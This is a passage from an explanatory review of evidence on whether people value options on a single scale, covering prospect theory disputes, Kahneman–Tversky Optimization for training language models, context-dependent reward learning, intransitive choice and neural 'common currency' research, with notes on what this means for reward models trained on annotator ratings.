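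A mirror carries no risk, so attitudes to risk cannot affect its value. But Oprea found that people overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued those with many, as they did with lotteries. He also found something like loss aversion. He concluded that these patterns mostly come from the difficulty of combining many numbers into one value. If so, they are mistakes rather than preferences, and a developer would not want a reward model to copy them.

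Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and two colleagues disputed this in 2025. About three quarters of Oprea's participants made mistakes on questions testing whether they understood the task, so many may have valued the mirrors as if they were lotteries. Those who made no mistakes valued mirrors at close to the right amount on average, but their values for lotteries still followed prospect theory.

People who understand the instructions are probably also better at working out averages, so dropping everyone else removes the people most affected by complexity. But if complexity were the whole explanation, the people who could value the mirrors should also have valued the lotteries at their averages, unless they disliked risk for some other reason. The criticism therefore undermines Oprea's strong conclusion more than the general idea that complexity plays some part. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber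 had already reported in 2023 that people who felt less sure of their valuations weighted probabilities more unevenly, which also suggests that difficulty matters.

### What very large sets of choices add

Most of these disputes rely on a few dozen gambles. Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles from people online, and in 2021 used neural networks to search for the theory that best predicted them. They placed different restrictions on the networks:

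- In expected utility theory, the network could learn any utility function but had to use the stated probabilities.
- In prospect theory, it could learn any utility function and any weighting function.
- In a broader class, it could learn any rule that gave each gamble its own value, regardless of the gamble it was paired with.
- In the least restricted class, the value of a gamble could also depend on the other gamble in the pair.

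Prospect theory predicted choices better than expected utility theory, even when each theory used the best functions the network could find. With enough data, the context-dependent model predicted choices better than every model that valued gambles separately. This is evidence against a unified utility representation. Decoys cannot explain the result, because each choice had only two options.

Only limited context was needed, though. Peterson and colleagues built a simpler model with two utility functions and two weighting functions, which a network combines differently depending on both gambles in the pair. This model predicted choices almost as well as the unrestricted one. People may therefore have a small number of stable ways of valuing gambles and use different ones depending on the pair.

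Tobias Thomas and colleagues questioned part of this result in 2024. They found that models trained on Peterson's online data did not transfer well to a laboratory study, or vice versa. When one gamble was clearly better than the other, the online participants chose it less reliably than the laboratory participants did, which suggests that they made more random errors. Some of what the networks learned may therefore reflect inattention among the online participants. Developers who collect preference labels online face the same problem.

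Ori Plonsky and colleagues reported in 2025 that a hybrid model predicts better than both the neural networks and dozens of behavioural theories. It builds on BEAST, an older model with no loss aversion parameter or probability weighting function. In BEAST, people estimate the average payoff of each gamble and also imagine a few possible outcomes, sometimes pessimistically and sometimes to avoid regret. The hybrid feeds BEAST's predictions and other features of the gambles into a standard machine learning method. It also predicted well in new experimental settings. So although prospect theory summarises many choices between gambles well, it is no longer the most accurate predictor, and its parameters need not correspond to anything in people's heads.

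In the same year, Marcel Binz and colleagues released Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment. But Centaur doesn't have to assign fixed values to options, so its accuracy doesn't show that people do.

### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

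Some AI researchers have built a value function modelled on prospect theory into training. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains the AI system without a separate reward model and needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer.

KTO starts by measuring how much more likely the system has become to give an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

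$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the system in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before this training. The quantity $r$ acts as the reward for the answer, although it comes from the system's own probabilities. The loss is

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\right] & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\right] & \text{if it is undesirable,} \end{cases}$$

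where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ controls how quickly the curve flattens, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the weights of the two kinds of answer.

The reference point $z_0$ is, in principle, the average of $r$ over the answers that the system would now give. Sampling those answers is slow, so KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages $r$ over these mismatched pairs and replaces any negative result with zero. All the examples in the batch share this reference point. If the system makes good answers more probable through a change that affects everything it writes, $z_0$ also rises and the loss barely improves, so the system has to learn what distinguishes the good answers.

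Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, $z_0$ is 2 and both weights are 1. A desirable answer with $r = 12$ has a loss of $1 - \sigma(1) \approx 0.27$, and an undesirable answer with the same $r$ has a loss of about 0.73. The gradient of the loss with respect to $r$ is largest when $r$ is near the reference point. At $r = 52$, the gradient is less than 3% of its maximum size, whichever label the answer has.

Labels can come from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. When the data are comparisons, Ethayarajh and colleagues label every preferred answer desirable and every rejected answer undesirable, which they admit is naive. Even if both answers are excellent, the model is trained to avoid the rejected one.

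However, separate labels can show whether people regard an answer as a gain or a loss, which comparisons cannot do because they do not fix the zero point of the scores for a prompt.

KTO matched or outperformed direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on comparisons, in language models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged most of these tests. With one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples.

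### Whether KTO works because it matches human biases

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that methods like KTO succeed partly because they reflect human biases in decision-making. Their experiments, which changed the loss one feature at a time, allow a partial test of this idea. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

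| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO, with equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a curve that flattens only for gains | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line in place of the curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with half the weight on desirable answers | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with twice the weight on desirable answers | 43.0 | 45.3 |
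| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |

The reference point and the S-shaped curve both help, but loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory, does not. Standard KTO has no loss aversion, since both weights are 1. Halving the weight on desirable answers makes undesirable ones count twice as much, which is close to the average human $\lambda$. This lowered both scores in the table, though it slightly raised a third score, for programming. After adjusting for the number of examples of each kind, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting desirable answers 1 to 1.5 times as heavily as undesirable ones. They suggest that weighting undesirable answers more heavily might suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

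The resemblance to people is loose in other ways too. KTO leaves out probability weighting, and its curve levels off completely, whereas the 1992 value function keeps rising. The researchers think that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles. They also show that DPO belongs to a class they call "human-aware losses", but the class allows any value function that never decreases, so membership is weak evidence that a loss resembles human judgement.

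A statistical explanation fits the results better. Because the curve flattens at both ends, KTO mostly ignores examples that are very hard to fit, many of which may have the wrong label. DPO continues to adjust the model to fit them. Ethayarajh and colleagues give this explanation. They also prove that when annotators disagree, DPO can favour the minority's answer in some conditions where equal-weight KTO moves towards the majority's. They expect DPO to do better on data with little noise or contradiction. Flattening the curve also has a drawback, since some hard examples have correct labels and KTO mostly ignores those too.

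In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) adapted KTO to image generators and compared three shapes of value function. The S-shaped function worked best, and human judges preferred images from the model trained with it to those from a DPO-trained model 69% of the time. But it also did best in a small experiment where the "desirable" and "undesirable" examples were points from two overlapping clusters. No person had judged these points, so human biases cannot explain the advantage there. Li and colleagues regard which utility function is best as an open question.

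In *Humanline* (2025), KTO's lead researcher Kawin Ethayarajh and two colleagues returned to prospect theory's idea of probability weighting. They argue that some training methods work well because they select examples in a way that resembles people's distorted perception of probability, and they add this selection to KTO, DPO and other methods. The altered methods matched the results of more expensive training on newly generated answers. As with KTO, better performance doesn't show that the resemblance to people caused it.

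By 2026, KTO was an established method but not the usual baseline. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, credit it with handling unpaired and heavily unbalanced data, but they test their own method only against DPO and SimPO, which both train on pairs. KTO remains most useful when developers have judgments of individual answers, because DPO cannot use these without a second answer to the same prompt for comparison.

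## How people learn values from rewards

In most of the experiments described so far, people could read what an option would pay. In daily life, they often have to try an option, such as a new restaurant, to find out how good it is. Psychologists study this learning with games in which people choose repeatedly between unfamiliar symbols and see how much money each choice brings. Results from these games suggest that the value people learn for an option depends partly on the other rewards they get in the same situation.

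### The learning rule

The standard model gives each option an estimated value $Q$ and updates it after every reward $R$:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(R - Q).$$

The difference $R - Q$ is the reward prediction error, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of that error added to the estimate. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and a new symbol starts at 0. If the symbol pays £1, its estimated value rises to 0.20. Another £1 raises it to 0.36, and a third trial that pays nothing lowers it to about 0.29. Over many trials, the estimate settles near the symbol's average reward. Choices between symbols follow the Bradley–Terry model, with these estimates as the scores.

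Someone who learned this way would have a single scale of value, because £1 would count the same wherever she received it. To fit human data, researchers measure $R$ from a reference point, so that escaping a loss can count as a reward. They also divide it by the range of rewards available in the same situation, which is called range adaptation. If the reference point is the lowest reward in the situation, this gives the formula that Soltani and colleagues applied to gambles on a screen, $R_{\text{rel}} = (R - R_{\min})/(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$.

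After rescaling, winning £1 instead of nothing counts as 1. So does winning 10p instead of nothing, or losing nothing instead of losing £1. This rescaling changes what the person learns from each reward, so its effects remain when she later meets the option in a different setting.

### Small stakes and large stakes

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, tested these changes on 60 people. In each session, participants learned about four fixed pairs of symbols, each shown 20 times. They could win €1 in one pair and 10 cents in another, and lose €1 in the third and 10 cents in the fourth. In a winning pair, the better symbol paid out 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. In a losing pair, the better symbol lost money 25% of the time and the worse one 75%.

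After two sessions, participants took a test they had not expected. They chose between all 28 possible pairings of the last eight symbols, four times each, without seeing any results. Averaged across pairings, they chose the better symbol from the 10-cent winning pair 71% of the time and the worse symbol from the €1 pair only 41% of the time. Yet the first is worth 7.5 cents on average ($0.75 \times 10$) and the second 25 cents ($0.25 \times 100$). Participants also preferred the less valuable symbol when they chose directly between these two.

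To explain this, Bavard and colleagues proposed that people learn from a mixture of the rescaled reward and the actual one:

$$R_{\text{mix}} = \omega R_{\text{rel}} + (1-\omega) R.$$

When they fitted this model to the final test, the average $\omega$ was 0.50. The table shows the values that a learner with this $\omega$ would eventually reach.

| Symbol | Average reward (€) | Average rescaled reward | Equal mixture |
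|---|---|---|---|
| Wins €1, 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wins €1, 25% of the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wins 10 cents, 75% of the time | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Wins 10 cents, 25% of the time | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Loses 10 cents, 25% of the time | −0.025 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Loses 10 cents, 75% of the time | −0.075 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Loses €1, 25% of the time | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
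| Loses €1, 75% of the time | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The mixture puts the better 10-cent symbol (0.41) above the worse €1 symbol (0.25), as participants did. Any $\omega$ above about 0.26 gives the same order.

An ordinary utility function could also explain this reversal. If winning €1 is less than three times as good as winning 10 cents, a 75% chance of 10 cents is better than a 25% chance of €1. But participants also preferred the symbol that sometimes lost 10 cents to the one that sometimes won 10 cents. No utility function that rises with money can rank them that way, because the best outcome of the first symbol, winning nothing, was the worst outcome of the second.

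Participants who rescaled rewards more (those with a higher $\omega$) chose better within the 10-cent pairs during learning, where the rewards differed very little, but made more mistakes in the final test. Rescaling took time to develop, with actual rewards predicting choices better in the first half of a session and rescaled rewards predicting them better in the second. Rescaling was stronger in the group of 40 who saw the result of the rejected symbol on half the trials than in the group of 20 who never saw it. Participants learned equally well from gains and losses, although loss aversion would suggest better learning when they could lose money.

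People may have answered the final test carelessly because it involved no money. Careless answers would have moved their choices towards 50%, so they would not explain why the choices reversed.

### The same reversal in 11 countries

Most studies of this kind use participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, 2023) reports results from a similar game with 561 people in Argentina, Chile, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Morocco, Russia and the United States. Participants learned about pairs of symbols that gave either 10 points or nothing, and pairs that gave either 1 point or nothing. They then chose between a symbol that gave 1 point 75% of the time and one that gave 10 points 25% of the time. They chose the second symbol only 33% of the time, although its average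 reward was more than three times as high (2.5 points against 0.75). The figure was below 50% in every country.

To check whether participants simply disliked risk, Anlló and colleagues offered the same people the same gambles with the odds and prizes written out. About 60% of choices then went to the 10-point gamble. Dislike of risk may account for some of the remaining 40%, but it can't explain why people chose that gamble so much less often when they had learned the odds themselves.

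Answers varied between countries much more for the written gambles than for the learned ones. Anlló and colleagues conclude that context-dependent learning is a "hardcoded" feature of human cognition. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the effect is widespread, because the participants were mostly young adults (average age 24) and all played the same game.

### Range or total

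The 2018 results show that people rescale rewards, but not which formula they use. Divisive normalisation, which divides each reward by the total of those on offer, makes similar predictions to range normalisation in many experiments of this kind. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, distinguished between the two by varying both the number of symbols in a set and the range of their rewards. Adding a symbol whose reward falls between the lowest and highest leaves the range unchanged but increases the total.

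| Average points of the symbols in the set | Best symbol's value, using the range | Best symbol's value, using the total |
|---|---|---|
| 14 and 50 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 14, 32 and 50 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 14 and 86 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 14, 50 and 86 | 1 | 0.57 |

If people divided by the total, they should have valued the best symbol from a set of three much less than the best symbol from a set of two. In later choices between symbols from different sets, 150 people showed no such drop. If anything, they chose the best symbols from sets of three slightly more often. Three further groups of 50 saw slightly different sets and showed broadly the same result. This is strong evidence that people don't divide by the total when they learn values, though it doesn't settle how they evaluate options in one-off choices.

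Range adaptation did not fit perfectly either. It gives the middle symbol in each set of three a value of 0.5, but participants chose middle symbols almost as rarely as the worst ones. To fit this, Bavard and Palminteri had to raise the rescaled reward to a power of about 3, which turns 0.5 into roughly 0.13. In another experiment, they made the best symbol in some sets unavailable on half or three quarters of the trials, so participants had to choose among the others. Participants later chose the middle symbol much more often, although its rewards and the range had stayed the same.

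People also rated each symbol's average payoff on a scale from 0 to 100. Several symbols paid 50 points on average, but people rated them differently depending on whether 50 had been the best or the middle reward in the set. Simulated choices based on these ratings closely matched the real ones. So the distortion affects direct ratings as well as choices.

### Goals or repetition

In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) suggest that people set themselves the goal of picking the best available option and find it rewarding to succeed. This would explain why being able to choose the middle symbol makes it more valuable. In their model, the learner adds the actual reward to a goal signal, which is 1 if she picked the best available option and 0 if she didn't. For the 2018 experiment, this model is mathematically equivalent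 to the mixture that Bavard and colleagues used, so we can't tell from those data whether people rescale rewards or reward themselves for reaching goals.

Molinaro and Collins therefore designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. Fifty participants learned about two sets of three symbols, and the symbols in each set had average rewards of 14, 50 and 86 points. Sometimes all three symbols in a set appeared together. On other trials, the middle symbol in the first set appeared only with the worst one, and the middle symbol in the second set appeared only with the best one. As a result, the first set's middle symbol was the best option available in 20 of its 40 appearances, while the second set's middle symbol was never the best.

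If people rescale rewards by the range of the whole set, they should value the two middle symbols equally, but if reaching a goal is rewarding, they should value the first more. Participants chose the first 76% of the time when offered both, and they rated it at 56 points on average, compared with 39 for the second. The researchers had registered these predictions in advance and got the same results with a new sample.

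Range adaptation could still explain the preference if people treated each pair on the screen as a separate situation. The first middle symbol would then have been at the top of its range in every pair, and the second at the bottom. Molinaro and Collins tried to rule this out by leaving the unavailable symbol and its reward visible, and the preference remained. In older experiments, Molinaro and Collins's model fitted more participants than range adaptation did in two datasets, but slightly fewer in the 2018 one.

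A simpler explanation is that people tend to repeat what they have done before. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, combine the standard learning rule, applied to actual rewards, with a habit strength $H$ for each option:

$$H \leftarrow H + \eta\,(1 - H) \ \text{if chosen}, \qquad H \leftarrow H + \eta\,(0 - H) \ \text{if not chosen}.$$

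Here $\eta$ controls how quickly habits form, and the person chooses according to $Q + H$. Suppose someone picks the better symbol 80% of the time in every pair, so the better symbol's habit strength settles near 0.8 and the worse symbol's near 0.2. In the 2018 experiment, the better 10-cent symbol would then score about $0.075 + 0.8 = 0.875$ and the worse €1 symbol about $0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45$. Adding habit strength produces the reversal without any rescaling, and the learner doesn't need to know the range of rewards or which option was best.

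To test this account, Wagner and colleagues used pairs of symbols in which the better symbols were equally good. In one task, they paired a symbol that paid out 70% of the time with one that paid out 50% of the time, and another 70% symbol with one that paid out 20% of the time. The prize was the same in both pairs, so range adaptation predicts no preference between the two 70% symbols. The repetition account predicts that people will prefer the one paired with the 20% symbol, because they can more easily see that it is the better of its pair and so choose it more consistently.

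Across nine new tasks and six published datasets, people tended to prefer the options they had chosen more often, and rated them as more valuable. The repetition model fitted the data better than range adaptation, divisive normalisation and the goal model. The ratings suggest that repetition increases how much people value an option, beyond any habit of pressing the same button. But people also repeat choices because they think an option is good, so the causation could run in either direction.

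Whether the goal account predicts the same preference depends on the goal. If the goal is to win the prize, both 70% symbols achieve it equally often. If the goal is to do at least as well as the other symbol, and the two results are independent, the symbol with the weaker partner succeeds 94% of the time and the other 85%. The experiment by Molinaro and Collins does not rule out an effect of repetition either, because people had more reason to choose the middle symbol that was often the best on offer. A clearer test would make people choose a symbol repeatedly while they could see that a better one was available. The chosen symbol's value should rise if repetition matters, but not if what matters is success at picking the best option.

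Newer experiments support one assumption of the goal account, that people can learn from reaching a goal even when doing so earns them nothing. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026), participants learned which key to press for each of six pictures. In some blocks a correct answer earned a point, and in others it produced an abstract image that the experimenters had labelled as the goal for that trial. People learned from these images, but less well than from points, and they did worse as the number of different goal images increased from one to four.

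Molinaro and Collins propose that people gradually compress many goals into a simple rule, which leaves more working memory for learning. They tested this with coloured shapes as goals. With the same number of goal images, participants learned better when a single feature, such as being filled in, identified every goal than when they had to consider shape, colour and filling together. The experiments show that people can learn from reaching or missing a goal, but they don't show that this is why people misjudge options from different situations.

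### Comparing values across situations

All three explanations imply that a person's learned values can rank options correctly within a situation but wrongly across situations. Choices made within each situation may not reveal the problem. In the 2018 experiment, a model with a flattening utility function predicted choices during learning as well as the mixture did, and only the new pairings showed that it was wrong. The model in *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* (Hayes and Touchard, 2026) mixes a reward's position in the range of the whole experiment with its position in the range of the current trial. Likewise, Hayes and Touchard could estimate the balance between the two only in the experiment that ended with new pairings.

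Annotators' ratings could have the same problem. Suppose an annotator rates one batch of AI answers with true qualities of 2, 3 and 4, and another with qualities of 4, 6 and 8. If she uses the full range of the scale for each batch, an answer of quality 4 gets the top rating in the first and the bottom rating in the second. Even if she gives equal weight to the range of the batch and the range of all six answers, as Hayes and Touchard's model allows, the best answer in the first batch (quality 4) scores 0.67 and the middle answer in the second (quality 6) scores 0.58. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings would learn to rank these two answers in the wrong order.

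Annotators read answers instead of learning what symbols pay, so we don't know how large this effect is in their work. It may be smaller when they can see both answers at once, since people in the 11-country study chose much better when the odds and prizes were in front of them. The wording of the question may matter too. Molinaro and Collins cite an experiment by William Hayes and Douglas Wedell in which context influenced people less if they had periodically estimated how much each option would pay than if they had rated how they felt about it. Developers who want to combine ratings from different batches could check whether the ratings share a scale by asking annotators to compare some answers across batches directly.

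## Evidence for a single scale of value in choices and in the brain

There is good evidence that people represent value on a single scale, although most of the evidence so far counts against it. People's spending choices are often consistent enough to fit a utility function, and some brain activity rises with the value of goods as different as snacks and money. Many neuroscientists conclude that the brain compares unlike goods on a single internal scale, which they call a common currency.

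### Consistency when prices change

Economists can test whether someone's choices fit any utility function, without guessing its shape. Suppose a shopper spends £10 a week on apples and oranges. In the first week apples cost £1 and oranges £2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. She could have bought the second week's fruit for £8 in the first week, so her first choice implies that she prefers the first week's fruit. But she could also have bought the first week's fruit for £8 in the second week, so her second choice implies the opposite. If she likes more fruit, no utility function fits both choices.

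Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if someone's choices contain no contradictions of this kind, even across longer chains of choices, some utility function fits them all. He later proposed an index of how serious the contradictions are. It is the largest fraction by which we can multiply every budget and leave no contradictions. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The shopper scores 0.8, because with £8 she could only just have afforded the other week's fruit.

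Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman used this index in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). They gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budgets to divide between two accounts, at prices that varied from one budget to the next. A computer then picked one account at random and paid out its contents. The average score was about 0.88, compared with roughly 0.66 for simulated people who chose at random. Scores varied widely, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth.

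Most people in the study therefore came fairly close to maximising some utility function. But a high score doesn't show that they worked out the value of anything. Someone who always spends half her budget on each account scores 1, although her rule needs only division. The test also covers only one kind of choice in one format, and many of Loomes and Pogrebna's participants ranked bets differently when choosing between them than when stating a value for each.

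### Cycles and changing minds

The best-known evidence against transitivity comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4. Each step added one chance in 24 and took 25 cents off the prize. Participants saw the chances as shaded areas on a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, and people tended to choose the larger prize. When they compared the first gamble with the last, the difference in chances was obvious, and they tended to choose the gamble with the better chance of winning. Their preferences formed a cycle. But the experiment had only eight participants, whom Tversky had selected because they showed signs of this pattern in an earlier session.

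In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that such data don't show intransitive preferences. Suppose someone ranks three options ABC on a third of days, BCA on another third and CAB on the rest. She then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability two thirds. Her majority choices form a cycle even though her ranking on any given day is transitive.

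Changing rankings can explain only weak cycles, because the choice probabilities must satisfy

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1.$$

In the example, the left side is $\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$, which is just within the limit. If she made each choice in the cycle 80% of the time, the left side would be 1.4, and no mixture of transitive rankings could produce her choices. Regenwetter and his colleagues reconsidered data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies and found that many were consistent with transitive preferences that vary.

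Michael Birnbaum objected that pooling choices over many trials can hide real cycles, although his own experiments with similar gambles also found very few people who chose in cycles. In 2018, however, David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna reported predictable cycles, using lotteries in which each option usually pays more than the next. A lottery that pays 15, 15 or 3 with equal chances beats a certain 10 two thirds of the time. The certain 10 beats a lottery that pays 27, 5 or 5 two thirds of the time, and that lottery beats the first one five times out of nine. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. Intransitive choice seems to be real but uncommon, and researchers mostly find it with options designed to produce it.

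This is encouraging for random utility models, but less so for reward models. If an annotator's preferences changed from day to day like those of the person above, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model would give all three answers the same score and predict even odds for every pair, even though her preferences were transitive on each day.

### Finding an exchange rate in the brain

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad developed the main method of looking for a common currency in single neurons. They offered monkeys two juices in varying amounts and recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just behind the eyes. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, adapted the task for mice, with sugar water as juice A and plain water as juice B. They fitted each mouse's choices with

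$$P(\text{choose B}) = \sigma\!\left(a_0 + a_1 \ln\frac{q_B}{q_A}\right), \qquad \rho = e^{-a_0/a_1},$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the amounts on offer and $a_1$ measures how reliably the mouse chooses. The exchange rate $\rho$ is the amount of B that the mouse likes as much as one unit of A.

In one session, $\rho$ was 2.2 and $a_1$ was 2.1. With these values, the formula predicts that the mouse will choose water over one unit of sugar water 16% of the time when offered one unit of water, and 78% of the time when offered four. The formula is a Bradley–Terry model in which each offer's score is 2.1 times the logarithm of its value in units of water.

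The researchers can now express the value of every offer in units of plain water. One unit of sugar water is worth 2.2, two are worth 4.4, and three units of plain water are worth 3. If a neuron encodes value, its firing should rise steadily with these numbers whichever liquid is on offer. If it encoded only amount, it would fire more for three units of plain water than for two of sugar water.

In monkeys, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three groups of neurons. One encodes the value of a particular juice on offer, another encodes which juice the monkey chooses, and a third encodes the value of the chosen juice. The neurons' activity did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right. *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007) also reports that the neurons' response to a juice did not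 depend on which other juice was offered with it. This is striking given how much evidence there is of context effects.

Exchange rates on a single scale should be transitive, so if one unit of A is worth two of B, and one of B is worth three of C, one of A should be worth six of C. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, trained rats to choose between food pellets in six flavours. The rats' exchange rates were stable from one session to the next and transitive across pairs that shared a flavour.

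The neurons are less uniform than this summary suggests. In mice, they mostly encoded the value of the option on one side rather than the value of a particular liquid. In monkeys choosing between juices that took different amounts of effort to get, *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* found that some neurons encoded the value of a particular juice, while others encoded the value of the high-effort or low-effort option. Neurons also adapt to the range of values available, so the same firing rate can stand for different values in different sessions. Some later step has to correct for this, because *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range did not change the monkeys' preferences.

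### Food, money and trinkets

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Researchers most often link value to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which overlaps with the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes evidence that activity there reflects how much people will pay for food in an auction.

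In 2009, Vikram Chib and colleagues found that as people made choices about snacks, money and trinkets, activity in an overlapping part of the vmPFC rose with the value of all three. Overlap alone doesn't establish a common scale, because £5 worth of food might produce twice as much activity as £5 in cash. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher tested for a common scale in 2011, using risky choices for money and food. The value of both affected activity in the vmPFC and in the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, but only the vmPFC showed significant evidence of a scale that could support comparisons between money and food. Other regions responded mainly to one kind of reward.

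Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable combined 206 fMRI studies in a 2013 meta-analysis and found that activity in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum rises with value, both when people choose and when they receive a reward. John Clithero and Antonio Rangel also found a consistent link between value and vmPFC activity across 81 studies. The correlation is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. But each point in an fMRI image averages the activity of a huge number of neurons, so separate groups of neurons that respond to food and to money could look like a single signal.

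More recent work extends the idea to information as a reward. In 2024 Ethan Bromberg-Martin, Ilya Monosov and colleagues studied how people and monkeys trade a larger reward against finding out early what the reward will be. In monkeys, neurons in the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain, combined the value of information with the value of juice, and activity there affected the monkeys' choices. This is some of the best evidence that single neurons can represent the values of very different goods on one scale, though these neurons are far from the orbitofrontal cortex.

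### Stimulating the value signal

To test whether animals use these signals to choose, which correlations can't show, Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory passed small electric currents through monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex while the animals looked at one juice and then another. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), low currents raised the value of offers and biased choices in a predictable direction.

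The prediction comes from range adaptation. Suppose the values of juice A vary from 0 to 10 during a session, those of juice B vary from 0 to 4, and the neurons for each juice use their full firing range to cover those values. If the current raises the firing of both groups by a tenth of that range, it adds 1.0 to the value of A but only 0.4 to the value of B, so the monkey should choose A more often. Across sessions, stimulation shifted choices towards the juice with the wider range, most strongly at 50 microamps.

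Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, then tried currents of only 5 to 15 microamps. They stimulated during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42. The exchange rate stayed about the same in both cases, but stimulation during the second offer made choices noisier. The monkey can't compare the juices until it has seen both, so they conclude that the current disrupted the comparison and left the values intact. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, had independently found that many neurons in this area encode the difference in value once the second option appears.

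Choices became noisier at the weakest and strongest stimulation currents but not at 25 or 50 microamps, which is hard to explain. Ballesta and colleagues speculate that very weak currents mainly excite inhibitory neurons, which disrupts the comparison between options.

### Switching the region off

If choice depends on value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex, an animal should choose badly without them. Researchers test this in rodents by making neurons sensitive to light and then using light to silence the region during some choices, but the results conflict.

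| Experiment | Animals | Part silenced | Method | Effect on choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | 6 rats | Medial | Light-driven pump that silences neurons | None detected |
| Earlier experiment by the same group | Rats | Lateral | Same pump | None detected |
| Kuwabara and colleagues | 7 mice | Lateral | Light that excites inhibitory neurons | Exchange rates became erratic and choices noisier |
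| Gore and colleagues | 12 rats | Ventrolateral | Light-driven channel that silences neurons | Choices became noisier and flavour preferences changed |

Gardner and colleagues' null result is fairly precise. When the medial orbitofrontal cortex was silenced, the rats' average exchange rate changed by only 0.3%, and the experiment could have detected a change of about 10%. The silencing method seems to have worked, because silencing the same region disrupted the rats' behavior in another task, which measured how long they would keep working as rewards became harder to earn.

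Kuwabara and colleagues offer several reasons why the earlier experiment on lateral cortex may have missed an effect. The virus that makes neurons sensitive to light spreads less reliably in rats than in mice, and exciting inhibitory neurons often shuts a region down more completely than the pump does. The rats also did the choice task first and the control task later, when the virus had had more time to work. This last reason is less persuasive for the medial experiment, because the rats' choices were just as normal after eight weeks of testing as at the start.

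A difference between species can't be the whole explanation. In Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, silencing the ventrolateral part of the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted rats' choices between blackcurrant and lemon water. On these trials, their preferences between the flavours no longer correlated with their usual preferences. When the same rats saw only one option at a time, they still responded faster to signals for larger drinks, so they could still see the signals and remember the amounts.

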